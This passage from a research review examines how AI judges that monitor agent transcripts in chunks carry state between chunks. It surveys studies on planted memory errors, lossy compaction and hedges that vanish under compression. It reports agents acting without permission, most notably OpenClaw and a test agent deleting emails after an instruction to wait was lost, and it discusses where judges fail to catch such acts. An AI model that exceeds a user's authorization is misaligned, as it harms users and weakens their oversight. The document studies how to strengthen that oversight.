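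The rates depend on the prompt, under which the judges had to report any error, including steps that were merely inefficient. A judge that looked only for serious violations might have a different rate of false flags. The labels seem fairly dependable. On the 15 runs that all three annotators labelled, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

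*Counsel* doesn't measure how often the judges missed an error, because the annotators reviewed only what the judges had flagged. For carried state, misses may be worse than false flags because, like dropped details, they leave no entry to question. The state might also gain a line such as "no problems so far", which could make the next call less likely to flag an error.

### Notes and explicit records in other judges

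Many recent judges gather evidence over several steps before they decide. You and colleagues describe this process with a state s_t. At each step the judge carries out a check a_t, receives a result o_t and updates the state. After the last step T, it derives a verdict ŷ from the state:

s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t), ŷ = g(s_T).

Here u serves as the writer. This judge can choose its own checks, such as reopening a file or rerunning a test, while a judge that only receives the next chunk cannot. These checks supply the outside evidence that the repair rate r depends on, if the judge uses them on old entries as well as new questions.

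Some of these judges in effect keep a running note. According to You and colleagues, a judge for agents that operate graphical interfaces filters the recent history and summarises older steps once the interaction becomes long. Sentient Agent, which evaluates emotional dynamics in conversation, updates a compact state after every turn. TALE, a fact-checking judge, carries all its search queries, evidence summaries and reflections into the next step. This avoids the information loss that comes with rewriting a note, but the record grows with every search.

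Other judges store separate items. Some judges of images and documents keep an index of image crops and pages so that a later step can reopen a particular one. The index entries are close to source pointers that the judge itself can follow. CodeVisionary, which judges generated code, writes a report at each stage and reuses the reports later. HERMES, which You and colleagues discuss in the earlier version, evaluates mathematical reasoning and keeps intermediate proof states. These proof states have a stronger basis than a model's summary of what happened, because a theorem prover can check a formal proof step.

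Other systems build an explicit record first and then judge from it. GEMA-Score extracts clinical entities from medical reports, and its later scoring has to cite them. NarrativeFactScore records what is true of each character in a long story and uses that record to find errors about the characters' states and relationships. Tracking characters this way is similar to tracking files and variables in a transcript. BEAGLE's fact sheet is also a record of this kind, but a script computes it.

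You et al. see traceability as the benefit of such designs, since a reader can follow the verdict back through the intermediate records. The risk, which they call upstream lock-in, is that a flawed extraction constrains every later judgment. If an extractor dropped the condition from the deployment permission, the verdict would be wrong, although a human could later trace the mistake through the judge's citation.

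The survey also warns that memory can preserve mistakes, so that a verdict appears well supported when its evidence is faulty. This could be a particular danger with ledgers, because an entry with a status and a step number may look checked even if a model filled in every field from a misreading. A vague sentence in a note gives the reader some reason to doubt it. The survey reports no test of whether judges trust ledger entries more than notes.

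Some judges also carry lessons between cases. FACT-AUDIT, which tests how well language models check facts, collects cases with poor results and uses them to revise the scenarios it tests next. This could improve a judge over time, but it doesn't help the judge keep track of who allowed what in the current transcript. You et al. find that few judges carry lessons between cases and that most keep only a short buffer within a single run.

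### What the published scores leave out

The existing systems show that a judge can work with a summary carried between steps, an index of evidence or a list of extracted facts, but few of their tests measure what the record contributes. You et al. collected scores for five judges that use tools, several agents or explicit checks, and compared them with three reasoning models trained as judges that use none of these. On RM-Bench, one of the three benchmarks compared, the best of the five scored 83.7%, the other four scored 50.2% to 66.9%, and the three simpler judges scored 70.4% to 73.9%. The judges run on different models with different training, so the gaps may have little to do with their procedures.

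These benchmarks also show little about how well a judge carries state between chunks, because all the material to be judged stays in view. RM-Bench, for example, presents pairs of responses and asks which is better. The survey notes that such benchmarks don't isolate the effects of planning, tool use, gathering evidence, combining results or deciding when to stop.

A test of the state a judge carries between chunks needs verdicts that depend on an earlier chunk. It should keep the judge, the chunks and the questions the same and change only the state. A comparison of formats would also need the note and the ledger to hold the same facts.

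Such a test needs many verdicts to detect a modest effect. Suppose that adding carried state changes one verdict in ten, and that 60% of the changes are improvements. Accuracy then rises by two percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the test would need about 190 changed verdicts, assuming that the verdicts are independent. That means 1,900 verdicts in total, about five times as many as in the 2024 memory test. The experts in that study spent a total of 86.5 hours on about 1,100 verdicts across three agents, so labelling 1,900 at the same pace would take about 150 hours. Choosing only cases where the answer depends on an earlier chunk would reduce the number needed, because carried state should change more of those verdicts.

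## Experiments that plant an error in the carried record

Researchers can study the effect of carried state by planting an error in it and leaving everything else unchanged. They have done this with models that do sums, answer questions about past conversations, serve customers and write code. None of these experiments tested a judge that reads transcripts in chunks, so the results apply to such judges only as far as the tasks are similar.

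### Reclaim evaluation

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, a preprint by an independent researcher, tested whether a model can still correct a mistake when only a short note of its earlier work survives. Each trial starts with a problem that includes a wrong intermediate value, and the model builds on that value for up to eight turns. A program then compresses the session into a note with a fixed character limit. A new session receives only this note and a correction, which names the error but doesn't give the right value. The reclaim rate is the probability that the model M now returns the right answer y*:

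RR = Pr[M(m, δ) = y* | M first adopted the error],

where m is the note and δ the correction. Every problem has a single known answer, so a program can score the result by exact match.

In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which comes to $46. The planted error puts the pens at $27 instead of $18, so the model arrives at $55. One version of the note keeps only the $55 total, and another keeps the items, quantities and prices but not the total. In the new session, the model is told that the pens subtotal is wrong. With the second note, it can work out 9 × 2 = 18 and 28 + 18 = 46, but with the first it can't, because that note omits the number of pens and their price.

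The note with the items is also longer, and the extra length alone might help a model. Kwon therefore added a third version, which keeps only the conclusion and adds neutral filler until it is at least as long as the note with the items. If length were the cause, models would also recover some of the answers with this padded note. The table gives reclaim rates at the strongest compression for a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B (96 runs per cell), and a much stronger one, Grok 4.3 (24 runs).

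| Task | Model | Conclusion only | Conclusion and filler | Source only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Arithmetic | Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Logic puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 9% | 79% |
| Logic puzzles | Grok 4.3 | 50% | 50% | 96% |

The filler made almost no difference. Grok recovered half the logic answers without the full source because those notes still contained a distorted clue, and it could sometimes infer the rest from that.

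Kwon concludes from this that a reader can correct a record only if the record keeps its source, meaning the inputs needed to work out the answer again. The preprint acknowledges that the zeros for arithmetic follow almost from the definition, since nobody can redo a sum without its inputs. It is more informative to see what writers keep when nobody tells them which facts are the source.

For that test, Llama wrote notes on sessions of about 25 turns, in which an inconspicuous rule, such as a rate or an exemption, determined a dollar amount. When Llama was told simply to summarise, the share of answers that a second model could recover from the notes fell from 46% to 0% as the size limit tightened. The notes kept names, places and the wrong conclusion but lost the rule. When Llama was told to keep whatever a reader would need to recompute the answer, the share stayed between 56% and 82%.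 Both kinds of note were summaries, and the difference came from the instruction about what to keep. A user's condition on a deployment is a similarly inconspicuous rule, so this test is probably the preprint's closest to a chunk judge's problem.

Kwon repeated the main test on τ-bench, a benchmark that scores a customer-service agent by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. Here the source was the product option the customer had asked for, and the conclusion was the exchange the agent had settled on. Across eight models, notes with the source led to the correct action in 76% of runs, compared with 6% for notes with the conclusion and 4% for padded notes. The rate with the source ranged from 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 100% for three other models. The 477 runs per condition come from only 12 retail cases, so the size of the gap is better established than how widely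 it holds.

### Wrong values and missing values

Kwon tested eight models with a note that contained only a wrong total and with an empty note. Four gave more wrong answers with the misleading note, while the other four, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer in both conditions. With the misleading note, Grok repeated the wrong total in 57% of runs and declined in the rest, and Llama gave a wrong answer in 17%. Both declined every time when the note was empty. Planted errors may exaggerate the danger, though, because Llama declined in all ten cases where its notes carried a mistake it had made on its own.

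Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, compared the effects of wrong and missing facts in a system that stores records of long conversations with text and images. They altered the record of an early turn, let the system make its later updates, and then asked a question that depended on the altered fact. Because any edit can change what a model does later, they also ran a control in which they only reordered the record's sentences. The system answered wrongly in 45% of cases when they planted a wrong value, against 2% in the control, and in 28% when they removed the fact, against 3%. In 97% of the wrong answers that followed a wrong value, the model cited the corrupted record as evidence.

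Omissions may seem the lesser problem in these results because the question in both experiments named the missing fact, which gave the model a chance to notice the gap. A judge gets no such prompt about a condition missing from its state.

The harm also depended heavily on whether another record or image supported the right answer. A wrong value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when none did, and by only 10 points when one did. Permissions are probably closer to the 68-point case than files and variables are, because a permission may appear in only one user message.

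When the model checked its own work without feedback on whether its answer was right, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases with a planted wrong value. Jiang and colleagues explain that if every record contains the same wrong value, a check against those records will pass. A judge that compares its ledger only with earlier versions of that ledger would have the same problem.

### Errors passed along a chain of notes

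Kwon built a test in which a note passes through many updates, as a chunk judge's state does. At each step, the model receives one new purchase and the previous step's note, and it reports the running total. A program then writes the next note, which is limited to 200 characters. The planted error adds $7 to the first purchase. After the last step, the model receives a correction and must report the true total.

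The test used 24 chains for Llama and 16 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at each length. The middle columns show the average number of wrong steps when the note kept only the running total. The last two columns show how often the final correction succeeded when the note kept the purchases.

| Steps in chain | Wrong steps, Llama | Wrong steps, Sonnet | Recovered with purchases, Llama | Recovered with purchases, Sonnet |
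|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 88% | 100% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 75% | 69% |
| 8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 0% | 0% |

Without a planted error, neither model got any step wrong at any chain length. With one, the number of wrong steps rose about tenfold as chains got longer, mostly because longer chains have more steps. The share of wrong steps rose only from 70–80% to about 90%. The error persisted more than it multiplied, as one would expect of an entry that was almost never repaired. When the note kept only totals, the final correction succeeded in at most 19% of chains, and in none of the eight-step ones.

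Notes that listed the purchases did better as long as there was room for them. The model typically got only the first step wrong, then reached the right total before anyone corrected it, because it redid the sum at every step. Keeping the source can therefore raise the repair rate even without outside help, if the reader works from the source each time.

This protection ended abruptly when the note filled up, because the program then dropped the oldest purchases and the model could not recover the total without them. A larger limit postpones the problem. In a separate test, a 300-character note held about 5 purchases and a 600-character note about 14. In the staging example, the same policy would discard the rule from step 1 first.

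A stronger reader does not overcome the limit, since Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama both scored zero when even one purchase was missing from the note. Kwon argues that capability matters most when part of the source survives, and cites a gap of 46 percentage points between the two models. But in the published figures, that gap appears at 14 purchases, where the note still held all 14, so Llama probably just had more trouble with a long sum.

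Incomplete notes also produced errors that were hard to notice. In all 96 runs with a truncated list, Opus added up the remaining purchases and gave the total without a warning. When the note also recorded how many of the original purchases it contained, Opus pointed out that some were missing or declined to answer in 94 of 96 runs. Llama did so in only 6. A program could add such a count to a ledger ("5 of 6 permissions kept") more easily than to prose, but a weak judge might ignore it.

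Kwon's other safeguard is a program, so it doesn't rely on the reader. Before saving a note, the program recomputes the answer from it and compares the result with the answer from the full session. This caught all 456 truncated notes. The check works because the answer is a sum. It would be much harder to write a program that checks whether a note still supports the right reading of "if the tests pass".

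### Errors that disappear from answers but stay in memory

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed planted errors through ordinary conversation. They built 144 dialogues of 15 turns, divided equally among six categories of remembered information: constraints, decisions, plans, preferences, profiles and routines. At turn 3 they gave the assistant a wrong answer about one fact, then traced the error through the remaining 12 turns. The assistants were two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B.

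The error could spread if it entered the assistant's memory or if the simulated user built on it in the next question. To separate these two effects, the team ran each dialogue four times, with the error only in the memory, only in the answer that prompted the user's next question, in both, or in neither.

Every planted error was still in memory one round later because the team kept only the 125 dialogues for Qwen and 120 for OLMo in which the error had entered memory. After one round, the planted error appeared in 58% of Qwen's ordinary answers and 64% of OLMo's, beyond the rate in clean dialogues, but in only 4% and 7% after twelve. It lasted longer in the stored memory and in answers to direct questions about the fact.

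A wrong permission could stay hidden in the same way. If the agent spends chunk 2 on work unrelated to production, the second judge's verdicts may all be correct even though the entry about production is wrong. Accurate verdicts are therefore weak evidence that the state is accurate, unless the judge needed the entry to reach them.

How long an error lasted depended on its category, but the order differed between the two models. Errors about preferences lasted longest in Qwen, and errors about plans lasted longest in OLMo. Errors about constraints, the category closest to permissions, generally faded faster or fluctuated more. This is at best slightly reassuring about permission errors, because the experiment used only two small models and 24 dialogues per category before exclusions.

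Xiao and colleagues also tried repairs on Qwen three rounds after the error. Restoring the dialogue alone reduced the remaining effect by 27.5%, restoring the memory alone by 70.2%, and restoring both by 98.3%. A judge's verdict on a finished transcript can't change what the user wrote next, so an error can't spread through the user's questions. This makes the judge's state the obvious place to repair, but a judge wouldn't have a clean copy to restore, as the researchers did.

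Correcting one entry may not be enough either, because later entries can depend on it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a faulty generalisation from an agent's memory doesn't by itself remove what the agent later derived from it. If the second judge wrote "all production changes so far were authorised" based on a wrong permission, that line would remain after the permission was corrected. A ledger could record which entries depend on which, so that a program could mark the dependent ones for review.

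### Results that count against structure

The errors in Xiao and colleagues' main test gradually disappeared from a memory that the model rewrote after each round. They mostly stayed in a second version, which stored each exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three most relevant ones. Separate entries would preserve correct facts too. The measurements don't show whether rewriting corrected the errors or dropped the subject altogether, and dropping the subject wouldn't help a judge.

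Prose also did better in a comparison of existing memory tools. Kwon gave the same sessions to LangChain's running summary and to mem0, which has a model extract facts and store them separately. Llama then tried to correct the error using each memory, with 24 runs per cell.

| Memory | Writer | Arithmetic recovered | Logic recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running summary | Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 50% |
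| Running summary | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 71% |
| mem0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 25% |
| mem0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 46% |

A stronger writer made the summary much better at arithmetic, largely because it kept the items. It did not improve mem0's arithmetic, and the average number of figures in mem0's memories that had never appeared in the session rose from 25.6 to 32.4. Some of these figures were correct calculations, but others were invented, such as a quantity of pens that would make the planted subtotal correct.

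This is evidence against loosely controlled extraction, and only indirectly against ledgers. Mem0 differs from the summary in its format, its retrieval and its writer's instructions, and it has no schema made for purchases. Kwon didn't test a ledger that accepted only an item, a quantity and a price, each with a source step. Such a ledger would leave less room for invented figures.

Fixed fields can also prevent a model from expressing doubt. In another version of the arithmetic test, the model had to answer in a number field and could not decline. Five of the six models then gave the inherited wrong total in 72% to 100% of runs, including four that had always declined in free text. The sixth, Llama, gave it in 49%. When the note was empty, the forced answers never matched the planted total, although many were wrong in other ways. When the field also accepted "INSUFFICIENT", the same five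 models gave no wrong totals, but Llama's rate of wrong answers was 48%, compared with 17% in free text.

The same thing happened with actions on τ-bench. When models working from a misleading note could transfer the customer to a human, the four strongest made the wrong exchange in at most 7% of runs. Without that option, Grok made the wrong exchange in 92% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 79% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47%. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly refused, and made it in 4%.

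Kwon tested fields for answers and actions, not fields inside a memory, so the results apply most directly to a chunk judge's verdict. A form that accepts only "violation" or "no violation" could turn a doubtful entry into a confident ruling. A comment box may not solve this if a program reads only the verdict. On real booking dialogues, Opus put the wrong time on its answer line in 49% of runs, even though it marked the time as unverified in each of those runs. A writer forced to choose between "allowed" and "forbidden" in a ledger would probably behave similarly, but that is an extrapolation.

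Adding fields for scope and source to a record doesn't by itself prevent harm when the record is wrong. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent stored records, each with a typed key and value and details of time, scope and source. They then changed one record per task, for example to make a protected code branch appear unprotected. Over 150 tasks, the share with a correct and safe outcome fell from 80.7% to 38.7%, and the share with an unsafe action rose from 0% to 42.7%.

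Their own system did much better with corrupted records, getting 93.3% correct and taking no unsafe actions. Before the agent acts, the system tests which records the action depends on and checks whether they still hold. It looks up facts about the repository, asks the developer about intentions, and stops the action if a necessary record remains "unresolved". The gain comes from this checking, and the fields supply the details it needs. A judge can rarely ask the user what a message meant, so the closest it can usually come is rereading the message.

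### The wrong permission in the staging example

Suppose the first judge misreads step 1, where the user allowed edits to staging only, and records that the agent may change both staging and production. Step 44 is a clue to the error, because the user would be unlikely to grant one conditional deployment to an agent that could already change production freely. If the second judge misses the clue, the third may clear the deployment under the general permission without applying the condition about tests.

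Now suppose a reviewer asks the third judge to recheck the permission. What it can do depends on what the first judge stored.

| Carried state | Result of the recheck |
|---|---|
| Note: "The agent may change staging and production" | Nothing to check; the judge can repeat the entry or return "unclear" |
| The same note with the user's words, "edit only staging" | The judge can see the conflict and correct the entry |
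| Ledger entry without a source pointer | As with the first note |
| Ledger entry with a pointer to step 1 | The judge can correct the entry if it can open step 1 |
| Ledger entry with the value "unknown" | The judge can withhold a ruling or look for the original message |

The wrong note and the wrong ledger entry without a pointer are equally hard to correct. Either format can include the user's own words, which make the error easier to correct and take little space ("one production deployment if the tests pass" is under 50 characters). It may be best to store the quotation without the first judge's interpretation. In one of Kwon's tests, Llama had a reclaim rate of 95% when the note kept both the purchases and the wrong total, and 100% when it kept only the purchases, though stronger models were unaffected. The third judge could still misread the user's words, but its misreading wouldn't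 carry over to later calls.

A pointer can replace a quotation if the transcript remains available. Kwon treats this as a separate case, in which the problem does not arise because the system can fetch the source when needed. Many chunk judges could do this, since the full transcript usually still exists.

The value "unknown" helps only when the first judge is uncertain about what it read. If it is confident in its misreading, it will enter "staging and production" even though the schema allows "unknown". If it enters "unknown", the third judge's verdict form must still accept "unclear".

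In practice there may be no reviewer to ask for a recheck. In Kwon's test, all three models returned the right total when asked "are you sure?" if the note included the source, but never without it. A routine prompt to compare each permission with the user's words might catch some errors, although reading a permission leaves more room for interpretation than adding up a bill. A weak judge might also accept the agent's own account over its note. When given a false correction with invented calculations, Llama kept to the true figures in its note in only 27% of runs, compared with 90% for Sonnet and 100% for Opus. An agent that writes "the user has approved changes to production" in chunk 3 could have a similar effect.

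Keeping the source doesn't protect against an entry that has gone out of date. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) plants this fault separately, by leaving an old memory active after a newer one should have replaced it. Here the first judge might correctly record "staging only", with a quotation and a pointer to step 1, and the second might miss the message at step 44. The third judge would then flag the deployment as forbidden outright, and rereading step 1 would only confirm the mistake. To find the error, it would have to search the later user messages for anything about production.

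## Experiments on what compression removes from notes

In ordinary use, the model writing the notes makes its own errors, mostly by leaving things out, whereas researchers chose the errors in the planted-error experiments and studied their effects. Much of the evidence on the model's own errors comes from compaction, in which a model replaces an agent's long history with a shorter text and the agent continues from there. A chunk judge's notes also shorten a long history, but the model that reads them has to assess the task instead of finishing it.

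### Why the writer cannot know what to keep

Later calls can't recover information from a summary that omits it, as the data-processing inequality implies. *KVMem* (2026), which describes a system for storing very long agent histories, points out that a compactor can therefore guarantee to keep everything a later step needs only if it knows in advance what that step will need.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction as a prediction about what will matter, made before the agent's later steps are known. Comparing the summary with the original history doesn't show whether the prediction was right, because the comparison treats all facts as equally important. Watching the agent afterwards doesn't help much either, because an agent working from the summary will act consistently with it, including any mistakes it contains.

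Slipstream delays the agent's switch to a summary so that it can check the summary against independent evidence. While the compactor writes the summary, the agent continues from the full history, for an average of 2.1 steps in web browsing and 3.7 in coding. A judge then compares the summary with those steps and gives two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether the summary supports the same plan and one for whether it contains the facts that the steps rely on. If the average of the two scores is at least 7, the agent switches to the summary plus the new steps. Otherwise, the system first repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis.

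The table compares this with ordinary compaction, in which the agent waits for the summary and always accepts it. Each range covers three settings for how long the history may grow before compaction.

| Task | Agent model | Ordinary compaction | Slipstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | Qwen3.5-9B | 20.4–23.4% | 29.2–30.8% |
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | Seed-OSS-36B | 29.6–38.0% | 35.8–40.6% |
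| Browsing (BrowseComp) | Qwen3.5-9B | 52.7–55.3% | 57.3–58.0% |
| Browsing (BrowseComp) | Seed-OSS-36B | 46.7–52.0% | 48.7–53.3% |

Accuracy rose with Slipstream in all twelve settings, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. In a test on coding with the smaller model, running the compactor in parallel without the judge left accuracy close to that of ordinary compaction, so the gain came from the judge's check. These comparisons don't include an agent that kept its full history, so they don't show how much of the accuracy lost to compaction was recovered.

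About 90% of the failures that Chen and colleagues found were omissions. In one browsing task, the summary left out the correct candidate from a list of three, and the agent never returned to it. One of the rarer failures looks much like a permission error. The agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another, but the instruction in the summary was to remove the function everywhere, and the code broke.

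Chen and colleagues also measured how soon a faulty summary affects what the agent does. In browsing, 97% of errors showed in the first step and all of them by the second. In coding, 60% showed in the first step, 88% by the third and 96% by the sixth. The finding that 88% to 100% of compaction errors surface within three steps comes from these figures. They cover only errors that visibly changed the agent's behaviour, so a summary that causes no trouble for three steps may still be missing something. In the staging example, the state after chunk 2 covers the first 60 steps, and it could omit something that doesn't matter until the agent deploys at step 71.

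When a transcript is finished, the next chunk already exists, so the judge doesn't need to run anything in parallel. A program could give a checker the new state and the next chunk, and ask which facts the chunk relies on that are missing from the state. This check would probably catch a lost port number if the agent kept using port 8081 without explanation. It would probably miss the lost condition on the deployment, since an agent that deploys without running tests isn't relying on that condition. A judge looking for misconduct often needs facts like this one, which the agent ignores, but Slipstream checks for the facts an agent uses.

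### Instructions that disappear

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explains that the size of her inbox triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Goldman (2026) gives a similar account in the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*.

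Yue's first-hand account is good evidence that the deletions happened, but weaker evidence about their cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and didn't know whether she had missed one. Her screenshot also shows the agent continuing after she sent three messages telling it to stop, which the loss of the first instruction doesn't explain.

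Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the proposed cause with a similar task in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent, gpt-oss-120b, reviewed an inbox under the same kind of instruction until its history passed 100,000 tokens. After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

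The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it survived (8%). This supports Yue's explanation, although the sessions came from only 20 random seeds and so aren't all independent. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Restoring a rule may therefore not be enough if the rest of the summary describes the task as deletion.

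In a wider test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long chats, tool-use sessions and research runs, and asked a model whether each summary still contained them. The compactors kept 17% of the instructions on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the dataset and settings, while two simpler methods that don't use a language model to write a summary kept essentially none. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints already present in real GitHub issues.

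Constraints survived much more often in real coding sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 user constraints in 44 sessions and found that 81% survived the next compaction. However, the two studies covered different kinds of constraints. Wang and colleagues studied rules separate from the task, which a compactor can drop while still describing the task correctly. More than a third of the 269 constraints were feature requirements, which describe what to build, and 93.8% of those survived. Compaction still dropped 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those that put something out of scope. A rule such as "edit only staging" is closest to the out-of-scope instructions, so its chance of surviving one compaction may be nearer 63% than 17% or 81%.

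Most compactors in Wang and colleagues' tests kept an instruction more often when it came late in the history, so they were more likely to lose rules that users set at the start. Retention was also higher for shorter histories, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens on one dataset. A chunk judge can use short chunks, but if it rewrites the whole state after each one, the extra rewrites could cancel the benefit.

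Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep constraints in a separate list. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and adds any constraint it finds to the list, which the system attaches to the ordinary summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the constraints, and the share of test questions on which a model followed them rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. When the compactor was instead told to look for constraints, it kept fewer than 40% of them on the chat data, compared with 90% for the list.

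This is probably the most useful result here for a chunk judge, since user messages are usually a small part of an agent's transcript. It doesn't show that fields are better than prose, because the list and the summary have different writers, inputs and update rules, and the list's entries could be plain sentences. If the list only grows, later readers also have to work out how its entries fit together. In the staging example, it would hold both "edit only staging" and the later permission to deploy, and the third judge would have to recognize that the permission allows an exception to the earlier instruction.

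Compaction of the agent's own context can also mislead the judge. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, store compaction summaries in records with the role "user". A judge that trusts anything in a user record could mistake a model's summary for the user's permission, and a source pointer to that record would make the entry look well supported. Both agents tag these summaries, so a program preparing the transcript could label them before the judge reads it.

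### Hedges that turn into facts

Compression can also keep a claim but remove the words that marked it as uncertain. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), a separate preprint from *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested whether words such as "may have" and "unconfirmed" survive. Each of 60 claims came in two versions that gave the same source and degree of certainty, one in brackets after the claim and the other in labelled fields. A model then compressed each note along with seven others into a total of 25 or 12 words. A reader who did not know which version had been used judged whether the result presented the claim as fact, presented it as uncertain, or omitted it.

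When Claude Haiku 4.5 compressed the notes, the uncertainty survived in 14.4% of cases if it was written in brackets and 30.3% if it was written in a field. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 40.8% of cases with brackets and 56.1% with fields. Fields did better than brackets on 37 claims and worse on 2 with Haiku, and better on 30 and worse on 8 with Sonnet. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and registered a prediction before testing them on Haiku. Fields again had an advantage of about 15.6 percentage points.

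The outcomes for Haiku at the 25-word limit show what happened to the rest:

| Original note | Kept as uncertain | Kept as plain fact | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| Brackets | 21% | 28% | 52% |

For a judge deciding whether someone gave permission, losing the hedge (the middle column) can be worse than losing the whole statement, because it removes the reason to check. Suppose a colleague of the user writes in chunk 2 that the user may have approved a second production deployment, and that this is unconfirmed. If the state later reads "user approved a second deployment", the third judge will clear a deployment that perhaps nobody authorised. If the state omits the entry, the judge will flag the deployment, and a reviewer can look for the approval.

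An early scoring bug inflated the advantage of fields. The model that read the compressed notes had to answer in JSON. When a note contained two expressions of doubt, the model listed both in invalid JSON, which the scorer counted as a lost hedge. These were some of the clearest cases of survival, and more of them came from bracketed notes than from fields. In that version of the experiment, the advantage of fields was 9.3 points with the bug and 4.0 after Kwon fixed it and reran the test. The later figures of about 15 points come from the repaired scorer, with more claims and tighter word limits.

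It is less clear why fields help. Labels helped more hedges survive on both models, while adding neutral words to the bracketed version didn't help on either. Writing the source and certainty in full sentences also worked. Calculating from the published differences, about 34% of the hedges in such sentences survived with Haiku and 54% with Sonnet, compared with 30% and 56% for fields. Kwon could not detect a difference between sentences and fields, although the data don't show that they are equivalent. A note such as "This came from Sam. It is unconfirmed." may do as well as a ledger entry, but a program can more easily check that a certainty field is present.

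Fields did badly when sources disagreed. A single source field had to hold both "sales said Helsinki" and "the account plan says Berlin", and the compressor tended to lose the disagreement. Permissions can have the same problem if two people give conflicting instructions, so a ledger probably needs room for more than one source per entry. Kwon didn't test such a schema. The experiment also used only two models from one company, and fields helped only a little at looser word limits.

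Repeated rewriting can also turn a plan into a completed action. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) followed conversation records through several rounds of rewriting. The share of records with a changed status, such as an intention recorded as an accomplished fact, rose from 15.8% to 78.1% by the fourth round with Gemma-4-31B as the writer, and from 12.0% to 92.6% with Qwen3-30B. Errors about when something happened rose from 8.4% to 69.7% and from 7.0% to 91.1%, respectively. The records and some settings also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. The result is still worrying for open commitments, because "will restore config.yml" could become "restored config.yml".

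### Checks that reject true entries

One response to these losses is to check each entry before storing it. Liu and Zhao had three models check 391 records that memory systems had written from long conversations. The conversations supported 313 of the records. The models accepted 84% to 97% of the supported records but also 59% to 89% of the other 78, depending on the model and method.

The passages cited in the writer's source pointers didn't fully support 42.5% of the records in one dataset and 51% in the other. A search of the earlier conversation found the missing support for about 60% of these, so a checker that reads only the cited passages will reject some correct records that a wider search would keep. But the wider search didn't reliably help the checker reject unsupported records. It slightly lowered their acceptance rate with Qwen and raised it with Gemma and Llama.

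A stricter check can also reject true entries. Liu and Zhao took supported records and, without changing the records or the evidence, asked the checkers to confirm four additional true details. Acceptance fell from 93.3% to 2.6% with Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% with Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 99.4% to 98.1% with Qwen. For Gemma, this is as if each extra check had passed only about 41% of the time. Qwen's scores fell in 98.7% of cases, but rarely by enough to change the decision.

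A checker has more to confirm when a ledger entry has many fields, so requiring every field to pass could remove permissions the rule is meant to protect. Keeping a doubtful entry and marking it as doubtful would be safer than deleting it. An entry can also be wrong as a whole even if each part is true. If the user allowed a deployment and the agent ran the tests, "the user allowed the deployment because the tests passed" adds a connection that neither step establishes. In another test, Qwen caught only 16.5% of such unsupported connections when it checked each claim separately, compared with 60.8% when it judged the record as a whole.

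### A rewrite that removed almost everything

A writer that rewrites the whole state can lose far more in one update than the steady few per cent assumed in the survival calculation. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use everyday apps. A model kept a growing text of useful strategies and rewrote all of it after each task. At step 60 the text had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the text to 122 tokens, less than 1% of its length, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any such text.

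Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They present a single case, which doesn't show how often it happens. To prevent it, they keep the text as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. After each task, a model proposes a few additions or changes, and an ordinary program merges them into the existing list. Because the model never rewrites the whole list, one bad update can't erase it.

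Their system scored on average 10.6% higher than the alternatives on agent tasks and 8.6% higher on financial tasks. It also uses a separate model call to draw lessons from each attempt and can go over the same tasks several times, so the gains can't be attributed to itemised updates alone. Its items hold general strategies, whereas a judge's state has to track particular files and permissions.

To save space, the program removes items with similar meanings. This step may need changing for a judge, because the program might treat "edit only staging" and "deploy only staging" as duplicates, although they limit different actions. A judge could keep the itemised updates and skip this step, but its state would be longer.

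### File paths and exact values

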